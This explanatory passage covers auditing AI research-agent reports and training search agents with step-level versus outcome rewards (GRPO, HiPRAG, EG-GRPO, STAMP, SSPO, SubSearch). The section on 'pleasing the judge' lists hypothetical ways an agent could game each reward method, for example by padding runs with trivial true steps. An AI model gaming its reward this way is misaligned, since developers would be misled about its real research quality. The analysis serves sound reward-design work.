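1. People decide what a sound answer needs before they read the report. A judge that has seen only the question can suggest additions.
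2. Rules test whether links work, quotations match the saved pages, calculations are right, and every figure in a comparison has a unit, period and definition. A failure sends the claim to the next step and doesn't yet count as an error.
3. An LLM judge, preferably a strong model different from the writer, reads the remaining claims and all the conclusions against the original pages, without the writer's notes. It answers narrow questions, such as which deaths a figure counts, and a fixed rule turns the answers into flags.
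4. People check the flags, every important conclusion and comparison, and a random sample of the claims that passed. Two people label part of the sample independently.
5. The auditor calculates recall and false alarms for each type of error, using planted errors where natural ones are too rare, and corrects the error rate. A change of agent, judge or subject means measuring again.

In the 1,000-claim example, checking every flagged claim and a fifth of the others means reviewing 308 claims by hand, plus any important conclusions not already among them. Checking only a sample of the flagged claims would reduce the work but make the estimates less certain.

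For the road-deaths report, the first step requires all four counts to share a definition. If the judge records the definitions correctly, a rule flags the mismatch, and a person decides whether the factor of 1.3 suits Country B. If the judge misses the footnote, a person still checks the comparison because it is the report's main conclusion.

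## Using step checks to correct a run and to train the agent

Once a person confirms that a comparison is wrong, the finding can help correct the report, improve the procedure behind it, or train the agent not to repeat the mistake. Any of these changes can introduce new errors.

### Repairing a research procedure by hand

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) described how they improved the procedures behind Elicit, an AI research assistant from the organisation Ought. One task was to identify the placebo used in a medical trial. In their first, simple procedure, a language model picked the most relevant section of the trial's paper and took the answer from it.

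The developers ran each procedure on papers with known answers and inspected the failures in ICE, a viewer that shows the input and output of every model call, so they could see whether the model had chosen the wrong section or misread the right one. They repaired the faulty step and ran the procedure again. One possible repair was to split the step in two, so that the model first listed every experiment and then checked each one for a placebo.

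On papers not used for development, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for placebos and from 53% to 70% for whether participants had followed the treatment. On questions about language-processing papers, it rose from 38% to 69%. Reppert and colleagues note that most of the repairs worked by helping the model handle long texts, so they might add much less with today's models.

Like oracle substitution, the method requires known answers. It also improves only later runs, so someone still has to correct the report the user already has.

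### What agents damage when they revise a report

The obvious way to correct a report is to ask the agent to revise it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, first released in January 2026) tested this with five agents. An LLM judge scored each report against a rubric. A simulated user then asked for one missing point or a change of format, or told the agent only to reflect on the report and revise it.

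The table shows how often the agents added the missing point, and what share of the points already covered got a lower score after each kind of request.

| Agent | Missing point added | Damage after a content request | Damage after a format request | Damage after "reflect and revise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 93% | 34% | 28% | 21% |
| LangChain | 93% | 39% | 24% | 9% |
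| Tongyi | 90% | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| DR Tulu | 90% | 24% | 14% | 11% |

Suppose a report covers 20 points and lacks 10, and the user asks for one of the missing ones. At these rates, the agent would almost certainly add it but weaken or remove about six of the 20. Some of that apparent damage may come from inconsistent grading, because a drop from full to partial coverage counts as damage and a judge may score the same passage differently the second time. Grading an unchanged report twice would show how much of the damage comes from the judge.

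Citations also got worse. After a content request, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for OpenAI's agent. When told only to reflect and revise, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

Repeated requests also undid earlier corrections. By the fourth version of its report, Perplexity's agent had kept only 66% of the additions the user had requested so far. Agents did less damage when one request covered several missing points, so an auditor should probably send the corrections together.

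Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a detailed edit plan. In the other, a separate model did the revision. These are the results for OpenAI's agent on a smaller set of questions:

| Method | Covered points damaged | Change in the share of cited claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision | 29.6% | −22.2 points |
| Edit plan | 16.1% | −26.3 points |
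| Separate reviser | 10.7% | −30.4 points |

Both remedies preserved more of the content, but the citations got worse. A user who asked for road deaths on a 30-day basis might get the corrected figure of 910 but lose the citation for one of the other counts.

### Feedback on the research

Asking the agent for one missing point doesn't explain why its research missed it. In June 2026, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues tested broader feedback in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*. The feedback described two or three gaps in the research, such as an area that needed more depth or a type of source to look for.

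They ran three models in LangChain's framework, which repeats the research and rewrites the whole report every time. The 50 tasks came with expert rubrics, and these are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | First report | After reflection alone | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
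| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

One round of feedback helped all three models. They met 35–40% of the criteria they had previously failed, but stopped meeting 13–17% of those they had met. The losses were nearly as large after reflection alone, at 13–16%, so they probably come mainly from rewriting the report rather than from the feedback. In the second round, GPT-4.1 stopped meeting 24% of the criteria it had met, and its score fell.

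Users may see smaller gains, because a language model wrote the feedback after seeing the report's rubric scores, and the same rubric then graded the next version. Sabharwal and colleagues told the model not to repeat the criteria, but it still had information about how the next version would be graded. Users without an expert rubric would need another source of feedback, such as an audit.

Their feedback on what went wrong in the research is also inferred from the report's grades rather than from the trace. An auditor with the trace could be more exact, for example by telling the agent that its researcher dropped the 24-hour limit from the note on Country B.

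### A test for any repair

A repair should meet three conditions:

- The error it targets becomes less common.
- Other errors don't become more common.
- Both results hold on fresh questions that nobody used to design the repair.

Suppose a developer tells the researcher agent to record a definition for every figure, and tests the instruction on 50 questions used to design it and 50 new ones. The agent answers every question both with and without the instruction.

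| | Design questions, before | Design questions, after | Fresh questions, before | Fresh questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that compare unlike figures | 14 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Unsupported claims per report | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The instruction reduces false comparisons, even on fresh questions. But it also adds three unsupported claims per report, an increase that doesn't appear on the design questions. Perhaps the agent now invents definitions when it can't find them, and the developer corrected this only in the cases that came up during development.

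Real repairs can fail in the same way. The edit plan and the separate reviser protected content but not citations, at least for OpenAI's agent. Repairs that change the writer's input, such as ClaimWriter or replacing notes with snippets, need the same test.

When correcting a single report, editing only the affected passages is safer than having the agent rewrite everything. The auditor should then recheck every sentence that differs from the previous draft. Even a small correction, such as changing B's 700 deaths to 910, can affect several sentences, and a provenance graph can help find them.

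### Rewarding the result or the steps

Correcting a report doesn't stop the agent from repeating the mistake in later ones, so developers also use checks in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to high rewards. Outcome supervision bases the reward only on the final result, while process supervision also scores the steps.

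Many search agents learn through an algorithm called GRPO, which Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, describe. The agent attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts then have an advantage of +1.73 and the incorrect ones −0.58. Training makes every step of a correct attempt more likely and every step of an incorrect attempt less likely.

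This penalizes a search that finds B's footnote if the orchestrator later ignores it, and rewards an unsupported guess if the answer happens to be right. Such undeserved rewards matter because successful runs often contain harmful errors too.

Early evidence on process supervision came from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that outcome feedback produced correct final answers efficiently because it needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped produce sound reasoning as well.

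Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained models to judge solutions to competition problems, using between 1 and 200 sample solutions per problem. At every amount of data, models trained on labels for each step did better than models trained only on whether the whole solution was right.

The two results are compatible because the studies used different problems and measured different things. On the competition problems, a solution with faulty reasoning could still reach the right answer, so checking final answers was a poor way to label solutions. Lightman and colleagues warn that their dataset may exaggerate this weakness. They therefore preferred a comparison in which a large model judged whether the whole solution was sound. Process supervision still did better in that comparison.

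Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. By that rule, outcome feedback suits a search question with one short answer much better than it suits a research report.

A later method, TIPS, uses outcomes to train a step checker. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reasons about each step of a solution and then predicts whether the outcome is right. The model is rewarded only for the prediction, but it also gets better at checking steps. This should work best when faulty steps lead to wrong outcomes, which happens less reliably in research.

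### Why research steps are harder to grade

A search can be sensible to try even if it fails, unlike a line of algebra, which is usually either valid or not. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search may find the needed fact, provide an indirect clue or just narrow the options. *SRR-Judge* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the open web has no list of correct searches, and that a small change in a query can bring up quite different pages.

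*STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that good steps and good outcomes are only loosely linked. In runs that ended with a right answer, 83.5% of the steps produced none of the evidence the researchers were looking for, while in failed runs, 7.0% of the steps produced some. The 83.5% weren't necessarily wasted, since a step may rule out a wrong candidate or show the agent where to look next.

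*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that training methods for agents often estimate the value of an action from the eventual outcome. This reliance on the outcome brings back part of the problem that step scores were supposed to solve.

### A reward for deciding when to search

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, give a bonus for good decisions about searching. Their method flags two kinds of faulty step:

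- Over-search: the agent looks something up, but the model gives an equivalent answer to the same query from memory.
- Under-search: the agent relies on memory, and a second model finds the step false or illogical.

All other steps count as sound. The reward is

R = A(1 − λ_f) + λ_f F + λ_p × A × F × N_corr / N

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, F is 1 for the correct format and 0 otherwise, and N_corr is the number of sound steps out of N. In the main experiments, λ_f is 0.2 and λ_p is 0.4. If both the answer and the format are correct, the reward reduces to 1 + 0.4 × N_corr / N.

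| Run | Answer | Sound steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and right | Right | 4 of 5 | 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.32 |
| Careless and right | Right | 2 of 5 | 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.16 |
| Careful and wrong | Wrong | 5 of 5 | 0.20 |

The bonus distinguishes only between runs that reach the right answer. An agent that retrieves all four road-death counts correctly but then names the wrong country earns 0.20, the same as an agent that gets everything wrong except the format.

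In six comparisons, adding the bonus to the reward raised average accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks by 4.8 to 11.2 percentage points. The largest gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, because the 7-billion-parameter model in that comparison scored only 53.3% without the bonus, less than a 3-billion-parameter model trained in the same way.

With the same model, the over-searching rate was 5.2% without the bonus and 2.3% with it. The paper's headline result is a larger fall, from 27% to 2.3%, because it compares against earlier methods.

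Rewarding the agent only for avoiding over-search lowered accuracy slightly below the baseline, and more of the steps without a search contained errors. Rewarding it only for avoiding under-search raised accuracy by 4 points, and rewarding both raised it by 4.8.

This reward could be harmful in training an agent to write reports, because it discourages lookups that are wasteful in a quiz but necessary in a report. A model that can produce "700 deaths" from memory would lose part of its bonus by opening the ministry's page, which has the footnote and which the report needs to cite.

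### Other sources of step scores

A developer can also get step scores from a trained judge, a list of needed facts, the pages the agent cites, or the agent's own model.

SRR-Judge, the trained judge, can rate each step during a run and, if the rating is below 4 out of 5, rewrite the reasoning and the action before the agent continues. In one example, an agent trying to identify an artist from biographical clues listed famous people at random and then searched for poets born between 1938 and 1941. The judge rated this step 3 and changed the search to focus on an unusual clue, a colloquial poet with an engineering degree.

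Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained the judge on ratings from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They then used the judge to choose and improve steps in training runs, and trained an agent on the runs that ended with a correct answer. Its average accuracy on difficult search benchmarks was more than 10 points higher than the base agent's. This gain also includes the effect of training on more successful runs.

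The judge's ratings had a correlation of at most 0.495 with whether the final answer was right, so they account for at most about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. The judge's training data also left out runs whose average rating conflicted with the outcome, so it may have learned to associate good steps with right answers. This filter could remove runs like the one about road deaths, where the searches were careful but the conclusion was false.

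EG-GRPO instead uses the facts from which the researchers built each training question. An LLM judge finds the step at which each fact first appeared, and the step's reward is the number of new facts divided by the total. If a question needs five facts and a search finds two new ones, the reward is 0.4. Finding them again later adds no reward. The method compares steps from runs that had found the same facts so far, then adds this step score to the usual outcome advantage.

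STAMP gives credit to the step that first brought up a page, provided that the final answer cites the page and the page supports a needed fact. Its formula for the adjusted advantage is

A × (1 + c) if A is positive, and A × (1 − c) if A is negative

where c is the step's credit, up to 0.10. With c = 0.06, an advantage of +1.73 becomes +1.83, and a penalty of −0.58 becomes −0.54. A useful search in a failed run therefore gets a slightly smaller penalty, but never a reward.

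*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSPO, which uses the model's own probabilities to adjust the penalty for each step in a failed run. The model rereads the run with hints about the evidence and a statement that its answer was wrong. SSPO halves the penalty for a step that becomes twice as likely with the hints, and increases the penalty, up to a limit, for a step that becomes less likely.

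An agent trained to copy the hinted model directly scored lower than one trained with ordinary GRPO. With the hints, the model needed only 3.5 tool calls per question instead of 17.7, so the agent that imitated it learned to stop searching early. The method also depends on another model to prepare the hints from the known answer. Without those hints, accuracy was no better than with GRPO.

*SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2026) scores steps without an outside judge. It represents texts as lists of numbers and uses these to measure how similar the texts are. A sub-question scores well if it resembles the pages it retrieves, and a set of sub-questions scores well if they resemble the original question but not each other. These scores add to the reward only when the final answer is wrong.

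The table compares each method with an outcome reward on the same model. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Model | Test | Outcome reward | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPRAG | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven benchmarks | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| EG-GRPO | Qwen3-4B | Average of five benchmarks | 27.3% | 32.3% |
| EG-GRPO | Qwen3-30B | Average of five benchmarks | 30.6% | 34.3% |
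| STAMP | Qwen3-30B | Three benchmarks combined | 24.1% | 26.7% |
| SSPO | Qwen3-8B | Average of three benchmarks | 43.6% | 46.0% |
| SubSearch | Qwen2.5-3B | Average of seven benchmarks | 32.2% | 36.7% |

Some of the gains are fragile. STAMP raised BrowseComp accuracy from 18.9% to 20.9%, but when Xu and colleagues gave each fact a third of the usual credit, accuracy was 17.8%, lower than with no step credit. If step credit helps, a smaller amount should give a result between 18.9% and 20.9%. The lower result suggests that accuracy can vary by a few points from one training run to the next, which is about the size of the gain.

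SubSearch's gain also depends on the starting model. The table shows the result for a base model. With an instruction-tuned version, SubSearch averaged 30.3%, lower than the 33.6% for Search-R1, an earlier agent trained on outcomes alone.

### Which scores cover the merging

Most of these methods score how the agent gathers evidence, not how it combines that evidence. If EG-GRPO's list for the road-deaths question contained only the four counts, an agent that found them all would get full credit for its evidence, even if it named the wrong country. Adding "B's 2024 count covers deaths within 24 hours" to the list would reward the agent for finding the definition, but not for using it.

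STAMP rules out comparisons by design. It gives credit only for relations that can be verified from a single document, and a comparison such as "B's deaths fell faster than A's" needs several documents.

Luo and colleagues found signs that too much weight on evidence can harm the final answer. On GAIA, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 45.9% as they increased the weight of the step score from 0 to 0.5, but fell to 37.2% at a weight of 1. They suggest that an agent with too strong an incentive to gather facts gets worse at combining them. This is plausible, but they didn't separately measure how well the agent combined facts.

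SRR-Judge comes closest to scoring the merge, because one of its criteria is whether the final answer is faithful to what the agent retrieved. But the judge receives a model's summaries of the web pages, so it would miss the false comparison if a summary left out B's footnote. HiPRAG's second model might also catch a false comparison in a step without a search, but the bonus applies only if the final answer is right.

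SSPO increased the penalty on the final step, where much of the merging happens, in 86.3% of the failed runs that Wu, Kuang and colleagues examined. The increase comes mostly from the model having access to the fact that the answer was wrong, rather than from it detecting a fault in how the agent combined the evidence.

A right answer is weak evidence that the merge was sound, as an example from Petcu and colleagues shows. Their agent was asked whether China CITIC Bank or UniCredit has more branches. It compared 773 branch offices at the end of 2011 with an undated figure of 8,500 and correctly chose UniCredit. The gap is so large that the date and the definition of a branch hardly matter. But the agent checked neither, and rewarding the right answer would encourage it to make the next comparison the same way, even if the figures were close.

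### What an agent could gain by pleasing the judge

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks that don't improve the research. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that models trained directly on a step judge's scores can exploit the judge's flaws without reasoning better. The tricks below are ways an agent might exploit each method, not behaviour observed in the studies.

| Method | What earns credit | A possible trick |
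|---|---|---|
| HiPRAG | A high share of sound steps | Add easy, true statements from memory |
| SRR-Judge | Steps that the judge rates highly | Write steps that sound clear and logical |
| EG-GRPO | Needed facts that appear in search results | Search broadly and ignore most of what comes back |
| STAMP | Cited pages that support needed facts | Cite more pages |
| SSPO | Steps that hints make more likely | Imitate focused searches without using the results |
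| SubSearch | Sub-questions that resemble the question and the pages | Repeat the wording of the question |

In the HiPRAG example, the careless run could add five trivial but true steps to its two sound ones, which would make 7 of its 10 steps sound and raise its reward from 1.16 to 1.28. Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite risk, in which a large bonus encourages short, cautious plans. An agent whose four steps are all sound would lose part of its bonus if it added a fifth that the judge flagged, even if that step corrected a mistake.

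The designs limit such tricks by tying the step score to the outcome. HiPRAG gives its bonus only for right answers, STAMP changes an advantage by at most 10%, and SSPO never turns a penalty into a reward. But these safeguards require a known answer. A developer who trains an agent to write reports usually has none and would have to rely far more on the judge, so the agent would gain more from exploiting the judge's flaws.

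*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* favours fixed program checks over learned judges. A program that compared each quoted definition with the saved page would catch an invented "within 30 days", though the agent could still quote the wrong sentence from the page.

Developers could also build training questions that reward careful merging. For example, they could write two versions of the road-deaths question with the same published counts. In one version, all four counts use the 30-day rule, so B made faster progress. In the other, B's 2024 count uses the 24-hour rule, so A made faster progress. An agent that ignores definitions would name B both times, and one that always applies the 1.3 correction to B's 2024 count would name A both times, so each would get one version wrong. To get both right, an agent has to find and use the definitions, so even a reward for the final answer alone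 would encourage it to check whether figures are comparable.

The gains above come from benchmarks with short answers, so they don't show whether step scores make reports more reliable. To find out, a developer could apply the test for repairs to the trained agent, using new report questions and counting false comparisons separately. The developer should leave at least one checker out of training, because the agent may have learned to satisfy the others.
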